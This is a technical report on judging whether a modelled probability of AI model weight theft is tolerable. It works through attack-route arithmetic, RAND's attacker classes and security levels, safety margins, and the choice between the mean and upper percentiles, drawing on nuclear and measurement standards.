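# Safety factors and upper bounds for judging whether a modelled risk of AI model theft is tolerable

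## The modelled theft probability, the tolerance and the gap between them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They take up terabytes of storage in the largest models, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Weight theft is copying the weights without the developer's permission, whether by an outside hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grievance.

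Model theft leaves the thief with less work to do than most theft of trade secrets. In its study of how to protect model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. To use the stolen weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the computation, which is harder to keep secret than the weights) and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or restrict its use. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

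A developer or regulator who wants to know whether security is good enough can build a risk model, an explicit calculation of how an attack might succeed. The model produces a modelled theft probability, which is the probability that a stated class of attacker steals the weights within a stated period. The decision-maker compares this with a tolerance, the highest theft probability they will accept for that attacker and period. A modelled probability of 1% is below a tolerance of 5%, but the 1% may be wrong by a factor of ten, and RAND thinks current assessments may well understate the threat. The decision-maker therefore also has to decide how far below the tolerance an estimate must be to pass.

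### From an attack route to a probability

An attack route is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the theft to succeed. RAND catalogued 38 techniques that attackers could combine into a route, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee, and finding a less well guarded copy of the weights. In a follow-up to that study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a real campaign usually chains several techniques of different types.

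The arithmetic is simple. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set it out for cyberattacks in general. Each step gets a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. The probability that the whole route succeeds is the product:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of passing them all, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on passing the earlier steps. Using each step's average success rate across all campaigns instead can understate the risk. Suppose half of all campaigns come from strong teams that pass each of two steps with probability 0.9, and half from weak teams that pass each with probability 0.1. The average success rate at each step is 0.5, and multiplying those averages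 gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true share is 41%, because most of the teams that pass the first step are strong. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages and that their inputs are illustrative priors they chose themselves.

If an attacker can get in by either of two independent routes, which work with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

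Experts may find it easier to answer several narrow questions than to estimate the yearly chance of theft directly. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which draws on expert workshops, participants found narrow questions easier to reason about, and their answers were easier to combine into a consensus. It leaves open whether this advantage remains once the analyst has multiplied the narrow answers back together.

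A single hypothetical example will serve from here on. One class of attacker, say a crime syndicate, mounts one campaign a year against a developer. The campaign has four steps:

| Step | Probability, given success so far | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a foothold on the company network | 0.5 | 50% |
| Obtain the privileges needed to reach the weights | 0.2 | 10% |
| Get past the controls around the weights themselves | 0.2 | 2% |
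| Copy the file out before anyone stops it | 0.5 | 1% |

The modelled theft probability is therefore 1% a year. The tolerance is 5% a year.

The number of campaigns matters as much as any of the four steps. If the syndicate's rivals join in and there are three independent campaigns a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With five campaigns it is 4.9%, and with six it is 5.9%, which exceeds the tolerance even though the developer's defences have not changed.

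Independence is a strong assumption. If all three campaigns would rely on the same flaw, and the 1% is the chance that the flaw exists, three campaigns carry the same 1% risk as one. If attackers learn from each other's failures, the later campaigns each have more than a 1% chance of succeeding, and the total can exceed 3%.

### How the 1% can mislead

Even if the probability of a theft this year is known to be exactly 1%, whether one happens is still a matter of chance, and further study of the defences cannot settle it. A year without a theft is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because a developer facing a 1% annual risk would avoid theft in about 99 years out of 100, and one facing a 10% risk would still avoid it in about 90.

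The inputs are also uncertain. Nobody knows that the second step has a probability of 0.2, so an honest analyst gives a range for each of the four steps, and these ranges combine into a distribution for the theft probability. In the running example, the distribution has a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 10%, which means that the analyst sees a 95% chance that the theft probability is 10% or less. The 95th percentile is an example of an upper percentile, and its ratio to the median, here 10, is the error factor.

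Modest errors in the estimates for each step can produce an error factor of 10 if they all go in the same direction. Raising the two steps at 0.5 to 0.8, and the two at 0.2 to 0.4, increases the product from 1% to 10.2%. None of those revisions would surprise a security engineer much.

The uncertainty about whether a single campaign would succeed also applies to the yearly probability of theft, because all campaigns face the same defences. With three campaigns a year, the median yearly probability is about 3%, but if the true probability per campaign is 10%, the yearly probability is 27%.

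An upper percentile differs from an upper confidence bound. The percentile comes from the analyst's own distribution, which includes judgement. The confidence bound is computed from data, such as the results of repeated attack tests, by a method that would give a limit at or above the true value in a stated share of repetitions. Both are often labelled "95%", but they can differ a great deal.

The third problem is an incomplete model. Suppose an engineer once made a second copy of the weights for a research project and left it on an ordinary server. That copy opens a separate route, and if the route has a 5% chance of success, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or just under 6%. The developer is over the tolerance even though all four of the original inputs are correct. Widening the ranges on those inputs would not have been a principled fix, because none of them refers to the second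 copy. Omitted risk is risk that a model leaves out or underrates. Some of it is impossible to list. RAND assumes that attackers, particularly states, have techniques that security experts do not yet know about.

Deep uncertainty is the usual term for cases where experts cannot agree on the right model or on probability distributions for its inputs. Theft by the strongest attackers plausibly fits that description, as RAND's interviews show.

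### RAND's feasibility scores and security levels

An analyst who needs numbers like 0.5 and 0.2 would naturally look first to RAND's 2024 study, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, among others. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and scored how feasible each attack technique is for each class. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system can resist.

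| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
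| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations of this class |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The feasibility scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and roughly represent the likelihood that a single operation can carry out the technique in the real world. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available defences, equivalent to SL1, unless the technique is aimed at a specific defence, in which case that defence is present. Success means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily getting them. Each score takes into account whether the weakness exists, whether the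 attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would be willing to, and it describes the most capable actor in the class. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, which RAND calls a conceptual centre of mass, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores and most commented on only a minority of the techniques.

RAND attaches no probabilities to the scores, so a 4 does not mean an 80% chance of success and is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as a 2. The scores therefore cannot go into the product formula, and an analyst who rescales them to run from 0 to 1 is making up the inputs. Even a correct conversion would give the wrong probability for most purposes, because the scores describe an average company with basic defences, and a leading AI developer should be harder to steal from.

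Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same 1 to 5 scale for the theft of algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind a model), and these scores are even more clearly not probabilities. Each expert gave every attack technique a binary rating, and the researchers aggregated the ratings and converted them to the scale. A high score therefore reflects how many experts thought an attack was feasible. Twenty experts could all consider an attack feasible while believing that it fails nine times in ten.

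An analyst can still use the scores to decide which routes a risk model must include for its output to be meaningful. RAND treated a technique as feasible for an attacker if it scored above 1, and put countermeasures into the lowest security level whose attackers could manage the technique. Eight of the 38 techniques score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a model built for criminals will miss some routes if the attacker is a state.

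The definitions of the security levels contain no probabilities either. "Likely" could mean 60% or 95%, and "most" doesn't specify how many operations get through. RAND would have found it hard to be more precise, because the experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging those two views would not produce a usable number.

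### What a tolerance must specify

A tolerance of 5% means little without a definition of the event it applies to, starting with who the attacker is. The same data centre might face a 1% risk from a criminal syndicate and a far higher one from a state, so a single figure for "theft" is ambiguous unless it refers to the attacker who poses the greatest risk.

The asset needs to be defined with the same care. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection, from training to on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. A tolerance set only for the main data centre does not apply to a customer's copy of the weights.

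The probability of theft depends on the period it covers. A 5% risk each year gives a 14% chance of at least one theft over three years, if the years are independent. Because a theft can't be undone, the decision-maker may care more about that total than about the risk in any single year.

Finally, whoever sets the tolerance must state whether it applies to each attempt or to all attempts in the period. In the running example, the 5% covers every campaign by the stated class of attacker in one year, against every copy of the weights. The risk model must therefore include the number of campaigns, and a developer cannot meet the tolerance just by showing that each attack would probably fail.

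### Tolerances stated in numbers

Few people have put a figure on the acceptable probability of model theft. The clearest case is Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027. Dean adopted RAND's attacker classes and quantified the security levels for weights. A system reaches a given level if it has a 95% probability of defending against an attempt by the corresponding class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. All five levels use the same 95% threshold and differ only in the attacker class.

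This looks like the 5% tolerance of the running example, but it is much looser because it applies to a single attempt. An attacker who made six such attempts in a year, one after the other, would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, again assuming independence. To keep the yearly risk at 5% against six attempts, each attempt would have to fail more than 99% of the time.

It is also unclear what the two months refer to. Dean describes OC4 operations as lasting a year and OC5 operations as lasting several years, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt of under two months unless the limit covers only the final stage, when the attacker copies the file out. Dean uses the 95% to define when a company has reached a level, so that a forecaster can say when that happens, and does not argue that a 5% chance of losing the weights is acceptable.

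The 2026 literature on thresholds has not filled the gap. Anterola and colleagues want common numerical floors across companies, but they cover only cyber misuse, biological misuse and the automation of AI research, not theft of weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of how much risk is acceptable in the planning stage of risk management, and deliberately proposes no specific solutions to the problems it lists.

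Developers' own safety frameworks state their aims for weight security in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in every policy it covered a commitment to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated adversaries as models become more dangerous. The details vary:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, recommends that developers of sufficiently dangerous models make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through stolen weights. For the more dangerous capabilities this would probably mean security of about SL4. It is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.
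- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people, with no probability of theft that these should achieve.
- METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, sets SL3 as the goal for several kinds of dangerous model, in order to stop theft by "most malicious attackers".

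None of these three gives a number for tolerable theft. A company that names SL3 or SL4 as its goal also adopts RAND's "likely", and RAND's experts disagree about what the higher levels require. So a decision-maker who wants to use a modelled probability has to set the tolerance. The 5% in the running example is an assumption that no authority has endorsed.

### Why a margin, and how large

The strongest official reason to keep an estimate well below a tolerance comes from the European Union. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models well enough that the systemic risks that could arise from model theft are acceptable. This duty ends when the developer publicly releases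 or securely deletes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to specify which attackers its security is meant to stop.

What counts as acceptable is a matter for Measure 4.1. Signatories set their own acceptance criteria, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin, a gap deliberately kept between the estimate and the limit. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

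1. the sources of the risk, for example a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
2. the assessment itself, for example tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
3. the effectiveness of the safeguards, which someone may circumvent, switch off or subvert.

Each of these applies to the running example. A more capable model is a more attractive target, so one campaign a year may become three. The past accuracy of similar assessments helps show whether the 1% is likely to be too low. The 0.2 given to each of the two steps is an estimate of how well the controls work, and an attacker will be trying to make them less effective.

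The measure does not specify how large the margin should be. It also does not require a probability, since signatories may express a risk estimate as a score or in words such as "moderate". Documents from OpenAI and METR also describe a margin without giving a figure. OpenAI's example of "appropriate safety margins" is treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company could not rule that out. This margin concerns what the model can do and does not translate into a gap between 1% and 5%.

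The Code's test concerns the harm that theft could lead to, so a regulator has to derive a tolerance for theft from a tolerance for harm. If the regulator would accept a 1% yearly chance of some serious harm and thinks that one theft in five would lead to it, the theft tolerance is 5% a year. If every theft would lead to the harm, the tolerance is 1%, and the running example has no gap between the modelled probability and the tolerance.

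Engineers usually create a margin for error with a safety factor, a number by which they multiply the estimate or divide the tolerance. In the running example, the median estimate of 1% stays within the 5% tolerance with any factor up to 5. With three campaigns a year, the largest factor that passes falls to about 1.7. The 95th percentile, 10%, is twice the tolerance even without a safety factor.

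A factor can correct a bias or add conservatism. If past models of the same type have underestimated the risk by half on average, doubling the estimate corrects for that bias and gives a better estimate. Conservatism means deliberately choosing assumptions that overstate the risk, such as supposing that every attacker is as good as the best in its class. An analyst who makes both adjustments without recording which is which may count the same concern twice. The wording of Measure 4.1 allows both, and a developer could call a factor of 1.5 or 50 appropriate without contradicting it.

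## Which number to compare with the tolerance: median, mean or upper percentile

In the running example, the median is below the 5% tolerance and the 95th percentile is above it, so two decision-makers with the same risk model can reach opposite verdicts.

### The numbers in the running example

An analyst can calculate the mean from a median and a 95th percentile only after choosing a shape for the distribution. Risk analysts often choose the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the uncertain quantity follows the bell-shaped normal curve. It is a natural choice for an attack route because the route's probability of success is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal curve. The route here has only four steps, so the lognormal is partly a convenience.

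Two numbers define a lognormal distribution: its median and σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so an error factor of 10 gives

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 1% × e^0.98 = 2.7%

The 5% tolerance is five times the median, or ln(5)/1.40 = 1.15 standard deviations above the centre. A normal curve has 12.5% of its area beyond that point, so the analyst's estimate implies a 12.5% chance that the true theft probability exceeds 5%.

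The mean is higher than the median because the true risk can be further above the median than below it. If the true risk is ten times the median, the median is 9 percentage points too low, but if it is a tenth of the median, the median is only 0.9 points too high. About 60% of the mean comes from the one-eighth of the distribution that lies above the tolerance.

| Number compared with the 5% tolerance | Value | Verdict | Highest median that would pass |
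|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | Pass | 5.0% |
| 70th percentile | 2.1% | Pass | 2.4% |
| Mean | 2.7% | Pass | 1.9% |
| 90th percentile | 6.0% | Fail | 0.8% |
| 95th percentile | 10.0% | Fail | 0.5% |

The error factor stays at 10 in the last column. The developer would have to halve its median risk, from 1% to 0.5%, to pass at the 95th percentile, but could let the median nearly double from 1% and still pass on the mean.

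A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so here it gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the theft probability is above 100%, which is impossible. Capping the probability at 100% only lowers the mean from 2.66% to 2.64%, but the cap would matter more if the distribution were much wider. The analyst also needs to know what kind of estimates went into the model. If the estimates for the four steps are the means of independent ranges, their product is already the mean, and adjusting it upwards would count the tail twice.

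### Why the mean is the probability of theft

Suppose a developer's defences have a 90% chance of being sound, in which case the probability of theft is 0.2% a year, and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw, in which case it is 25% a year. Among 1,000 such developers, about 900 would have sound defences and suffer roughly 2 thefts a year in total, while the other 100 would suffer about 25. That makes about 27 thefts a year, so the mean probability is 2.7%. The median is 0.2%, and someone who relied on it would expect only 2 thefts a year.

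The same reasoning works for a decision. Let L be the loss if a theft happens and C the cost of refusing to go ahead, for example by delaying a model until its security improves. If the theft probability is p, going ahead has an expected loss of p × L. The decision-maker doesn't know p, so they average over its distribution. Because L is fixed, it comes outside the average:

expected loss from going ahead = mean(p) × L

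Going ahead is better if this is less than C, which means

mean(p) < C / L

The tolerance is therefore C/L, and the mean is the number to compare with it. A tolerance of 5% implies that a theft is 20 times as bad as a refusal. The width of the distribution matters only through its effect on the mean, so a developer with a known risk of 2.7% should get the same answer as one whose risk might be 0.2% or 25% but has a mean of 2.7%.

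This argument holds only if every theft would do the same damage. Suppose a theft through the hidden flaw would do twice the damage, perhaps because nobody would notice it in time to warn anyone. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.2% × L + 0.1 × 25% × 2L, or 5.2% of L. That is more than the cost of refusing, even though the mean theft probability is still 2.7%. Here the decision-maker should compare expected losses directly.

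The argument also assumes that refusing removes the risk. If refusing only reduces it, the relevant number is the difference between the mean risk of accepting and the mean risk of refusing. Finally, the argument assumes that the decision-maker has to choose now. If they could first find out whether the flaw exists, the width of the distribution would matter a great deal.

### The case for an upper percentile

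Most of the people who would suffer from a theft don't decide whether to accept the risk. If the hidden flaw exists, the developer has exposed them to a 25% yearly risk, and they may not be satisfied that the average over the developer's uncertainty was tolerable. A regulator may owe them a statement about the risk itself, such as "we are 95% sure that the theft probability is below 5%". In the lognormal example, the regulator could say it was only 87.5% sure.

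But a percentile rule does not always protect those people better. For example, one developer might have a 94% chance of facing a theft probability of 0.1% and a 6% chance of facing one of 6%, while another has a 96% chance of facing 0.1% and a 4% chance of facing certain theft. A regulator using the 95th percentile rejects the first, whose mean theft probability is under 0.5%, and accepts the second, whose mean is 4.1%. The rule limits how often the regulator approves a developer who is over the tolerance, but does not account for how far over the developer is.

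People also often choose a percentile because they distrust the analyst's distribution. Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, in *PRA In Design*, report on a 2009 workshop about probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method the nuclear and space industries use to estimate the probabilities of accident sequences. One concern raised there was that analysts can be tempted to ignore uncertainties or use improvised methods that understate them.

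The mean is especially sensitive to this problem. In the running example, the top 5% of the distribution has an average theft probability of about 21%. Few analysts could justify choosing 21% over 80% for cases they consider so unlikely. But if those cases really average 80%, the mean rises from 2.7% to 5.6%, which is over the tolerance, while the median and the 95th percentile don't change.

A percentile taken from an overconfident distribution is also too low. An analyst who reports an error factor of 3 instead of 10, with the same median, gets a 95th percentile of 3% and passes, while the more honest analyst who reports 10 fails. A percentile rule therefore gives developers a reason to report narrow ranges, and a regulator who adopts one needs an independent check on how wide the ranges should be. The mean rule creates a weaker incentive to report narrow ranges, because cutting the error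 factor from 10 to 3 lowers the mean from 2.7% to 1.2%, and the developer passes either way.

An upper percentile is easiest to justify when a law or contract already specifies a level of assurance. "No more than 5%, with 95% assurance" is a different requirement from "no more than 5%", and only a percentile can show that a developer meets the first. The percentile has to come from the final distribution, because multiplying the 95th percentiles of the individual steps would compound the caution in each one.

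A decision-maker who faces fixed losses and would bear them personally should use the mean. One who answers to other people can reasonably add a percentile condition, but should keep the mean too, because the percentile can miss a small chance that theft is nearly certain. Either way, they should choose the rule when they set the tolerance, because choosing it after seeing the estimate would let them pick whichever rule gives the verdict they want.

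### When the ratio of costs sets the percentile

There is a well-known formula that turns the costs of two kinds of error into a percentile, and it is easy to apply to the wrong decision. Suppose a developer is deciding how many simultaneous intrusions its response team should be able to handle. Each intrusion beyond the team's capacity costs c_under, and each unit of unused capacity costs c_over. One more unit of capacity saves c_under if demand exceeds what the team can already handle, and wastes c_over if it doesn't. The developer should keep adding capacity until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when

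P(demand ≤ capacity) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

If a shortfall causes 19 times as much loss as an equal excess, the right-hand side is 0.95, and the developer should build for the 95th percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock.

The formula is for choosing how large to make a protection when the loss grows with the shortfall. Accepting or refusing a theft risk is a different kind of choice, because the loss does not grow with the amount by which the probability was underestimated. A theft does the same damage whether its probability was 6% or 60%.

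The 5% tolerance already accounts for theft being 20 times as bad as refusal. Choosing the 95th percentile to compare with it because 20/21 is about 95% would count that ratio twice.

### Several years of the same uncertain risk

The mean gives the right probability for one year, but compounding it over several years can overstate the risk. Take the developer with a 0.9 chance of a 0.2% risk and a 0.1 chance of a 25% risk, and suppose that whichever is true stays true for five years. The probability of at least one theft is

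0.9 × (1 − 0.998⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 8.5%

Treating the five years as independent, each with the mean risk of 2.7%, gives 12.7% instead.

The expected number of thefts over the five years is about 0.13 in both calculations, but thefts cluster when the uncertainty is shared. A developer with the hidden flaw would suffer 1.25 thefts on average, and thefts after the first do not add to the chance of having at least one. The 8.5% chance of at least one theft is the relevant number if the first theft does all the damage, but the expected number of thefts may matter more if the thief takes a new and more capable model each time.

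The risk is lower because each year without a theft makes the flaw less likely. After the first such year, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to 7.7%, and the mean risk for the second year falls to 2.1%. After four years without a theft, the mean risk for the fifth year is about 1.0%. These figures assume that the developer would notice a theft and that the attackers and defences stay the same, which is hard to believe over five years of AI development.

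Shared uncertainty has the opposite effect on steps that must all succeed. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two valves in a nuclear plant, where the system fails only if both fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, and squaring that gives about 2.3 in a million. But the analyst estimates both probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. The correct mean probability that both fail is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

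An attack route can have the same problem, as in the earlier example of strong and weak attack teams. If two steps depend on the competence of the developer's security team, an analyst who simulates the route should draw one value for it and use that value in both steps, instead of drawing each step separately.

### Rules that regulators and standards bodies use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses means. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers proposed changes to the terms on which it has licensed a nuclear plant. One of the measures it uses is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core:

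- If a change would increase the frequency by less than 1 in a million, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total frequency.
- If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the plant's total must be reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000.
- The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

The plant's operator compares the mean with these limits. This mean reflects uncertainty about the inputs and any model uncertainty the analyst has explicitly included.

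Drouin and colleagues, in their guidance for NRC staff on handling uncertainty, give several reasons for using the mean. It is simple, it fits classical decision theory, and the Commission intended its safety goals to be compared with means. They also cite a 1997 paper in which NRC staff noted that the means in typical nuclear risk assessments fall at around the 70th to 80th percentile. The mean in the running example is at the 76th percentile. The mean is therefore already above the median, and the gap grows as the analyst becomes less certain.

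NRC reviewers look at the 95th percentile, but it does not decide the category. If the mean is close to a limit without challenging it, and the 95th percentile does challenge it, Drouin and colleagues put the case in the lower category. The level of review depends on how near the mean is to the limit. A mean about ten times below the limit gets the lightest review, and one near the limit is likely to lead to an audit. The running example's mean is about half the tolerance, so it would need to fall to roughly 0.5% to qualify for the lightest review.

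A regulator of AI developers that compared only the mean risk of theft with its tolerance would be copying the NRC's use of means without the rest of the NRC's system. The NRC also keeps the boundaries between its categories deliberately blurry, considers the numbers alongside safety margins and layers of independent protection, and deals separately with risks that the model leaves out.

A stricter nuclear rule, the US regulation on storing used reactor fuel (10 CFR 50.68), limits how close the fuel may come to sustaining a chain reaction. It uses a multiplication factor that equals 1 when the reaction sustains itself. If the operator does not rely on boron in the pool to absorb neutrons, the factor must not exceed 0.95 "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level", even if pure water floods the racks.

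The first 95% is the share of possible values that must lie below the limit. The second is how often the method, if repeated, would produce a bound that covers at least that share. An analyst can get such a bound without assuming a particular distribution by taking the highest of 59 independent results, because the chance that all 59 fall in the lowest 95% of possible values is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

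A 95/95 criterion makes sense for stored fuel because analysts can test their calculations against experiments. Under NRC guidance, the analyst runs the computer code on laboratory experiments with known results, estimates the code's bias and the uncertainty in that bias, and uses both to set limits. Nobody has a comparable set of experiments for the theft of model weights. Running a theft model 59 times and taking the highest result would show how the analyst's assumptions vary, but not whether they are right.

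The international standard IEC 61511, which covers automatic safety systems in places such as refineries and chemical plants, applies caution to the inputs by requiring designers to use failure rates at an upper confidence bound of at least 70%, rather than the central estimate from a handful of recorded failures. This is much milder than a 95% rule. In the running example, the 70th percentile is 2.1%, below even the mean. The comparison is loose, because an analyst's percentile is not the same as a confidence bound calculated from failure data.

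The science of measurement has a more general version of the percentile rule. JCGM 106, a guide available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines the conformance probability as the probability that the true value is within the permitted range, given the measurement. In one of its examples, an electronic component must have a breakdown voltage of −5.40 volts or lower. The component measures −5.47 volts with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts, which is 1.4 standard uncertainties below the limit, so it has a 92% probability of conforming. In this report's running example, the conformance probability is 87.5%.

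A laboratory that wants more assurance can set an acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance limit. The safety margin between the two is called a guard band (*Decision Rule Guidance*, 2024). If the error factor is 10, a regulator who wants 95% assurance that the theft probability is below 5% would accept only medians up to 0.5%, which leaves a guard band of 4.5 percentage points.

A wider guard band reduces the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit but raises the chance of rejecting one that meets it. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), the same guide as JCGM 106, calls the first chance the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk, and treats the acceptance limit as a way to balance them.

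However, ISO/IEC restricts the procedures to measurable properties with an essentially unique true value. No instrument measures a theft probability, and two competent analysts with different information could reasonably give different ones. The guard-band arithmetic still works for theft, but the 87.5% is only as reliable as the judgement used to choose the distribution.

### Pass, fail or unresolved

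All the rules so far give one of two verdicts, but a rule can also allow a third, that the evidence does not settle the matter. Under such a rule, the developer passes if the whole uncertainty interval is below the tolerance, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is unresolved if the interval contains the tolerance. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard for checking whether something meets a numerical requirement, calls this third outcome "inconclusive". It also recommends keeping measurement uncertainty out of the limit. For theft, that would mean leaving the tolerance at 5% and putting any margin into the decision rule, where everyone can see it.

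The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile in the running example runs from 0.1% to 10%, so the result is unresolved. Most results would be unresolved, because with an error factor of 10 a developer passes only if its median is below 0.5% and fails only if its median is above 50%, which leaves a hundredfold range in between. The treatment of unresolved cases therefore matters most in practice, and ISO gives no rule for it.

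*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, considers how much an AI model increases someone's ability to cause harm. It says developers may check whether the mean increase is below the threshold or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is, depending on their statistical approach. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends further work with a larger sample to narrow it. In the running example, the choice between the mean and the upper end determines whether the risk is judged tolerable.

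Further investigation can be very valuable even when the mean is below the tolerance. The developer who has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw faces an expected loss of 2.7% of L by going ahead without it. If an investigation would reveal for certain whether the flaw exists, the developer could go ahead in the 90% of cases with no flaw and refuse in the other 10%. These cases add 0.18% and 0.5% of L respectively to the expected cost, for a total of about 0.7%, which saves 2% of L. Since refusing costs 5% of L, the investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than 40% as much as refusing.

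A larger sample reliably narrows an estimate of how much a model helps people in an experiment. More attack tests can narrow the estimate for a step in a known theft route, but they may never cover a route nobody has thought of, so the interval for the overall risk of theft could stay wide for years. A rule for theft that allows "unresolved" as a third outcome therefore needs a deadline and a default decision, or work could continue indefinitely without a finding that the risk is tolerable.

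The NRC's guide offers a useful model for the default. When an evaluation is more uncertain, the NRC expects operators to introduce a change more slowly and in phases. Operators can also compensate for weak analysis by limiting the scope of the change. Similarly, an AI developer with an unresolved result could keep the weights in a single data centre and delay installing them on customers' machines. This would reduce the risk during the investigation without treating the developer as having failed.

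Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a paper about structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25, and testing and field data give its AI system an estimated risk score of 0.18. The system is judged acceptable because 0.18 is less than 0.25. The example gives no uncertainty for the score, although elsewhere in the paper Lee and colleagues call for confidence levels and for carrying uncertainty through the calculation. If the error in the score is normally distributed, the 0.18 gives 95% assurance that the true score is below the threshold only if its standard uncertainty is at most (0.25 − 0.18)/1.645, or about 0.04. With a standard uncertainty of 0.1, the chance that the true score is above the threshold would be 24%.

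## Testing what the result depends on

The mean and percentiles in the running example come from a lognormal distribution, and nobody has enough data on stolen weights to check it. An analyst who doesn't trust that distribution can ask how wrong the four inputs would have to be for the theft probability to exceed 5%. This is sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the result changes. It requires a range of defensible values for each input, but not the probability of each value within that range.

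Ferson and Siegrist's *Verified computation with probabilities* lists three assumptions that analysts routinely make for mathematical convenience: that they know the input probabilities precisely, that the inputs are independent or depend on each other in a known way, and that the model has the right structure. An analyst can drop these assumptions one by one and then look for the values at which the verdict changes.

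### Varying one input at a time

Suppose the developer's security staff would accept any value from 0.3 to 0.7 for each of the first and last steps, gaining a foothold and copying the file out. They know less about the two middle steps, obtaining privileges and getting past the controls around the weights, and would accept any value from 0.05 to 0.5 for each. The analyst sets each input in turn to the bottom and then the top of its range, keeping the other three at their original values.

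| Step | Original value | Range | Theft probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a foothold | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Obtain privileges | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Get past the controls | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Copy the file out | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6% to 1.4% |

Every result is well below the tolerance. Even if the syndicate were certain to obtain the privileges, the theft probability would only rise to 5%.

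The inner steps affect the result most because the staff are less sure of their estimates for those steps. The result is a product, so raising any input by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, and the steps differ in importance only because some estimates could be more wrong than others.

This test allows for only one wrong estimate, which is a weakness. If the staff have overrated their security team, several of the estimates are probably too low.

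### Varying inputs together

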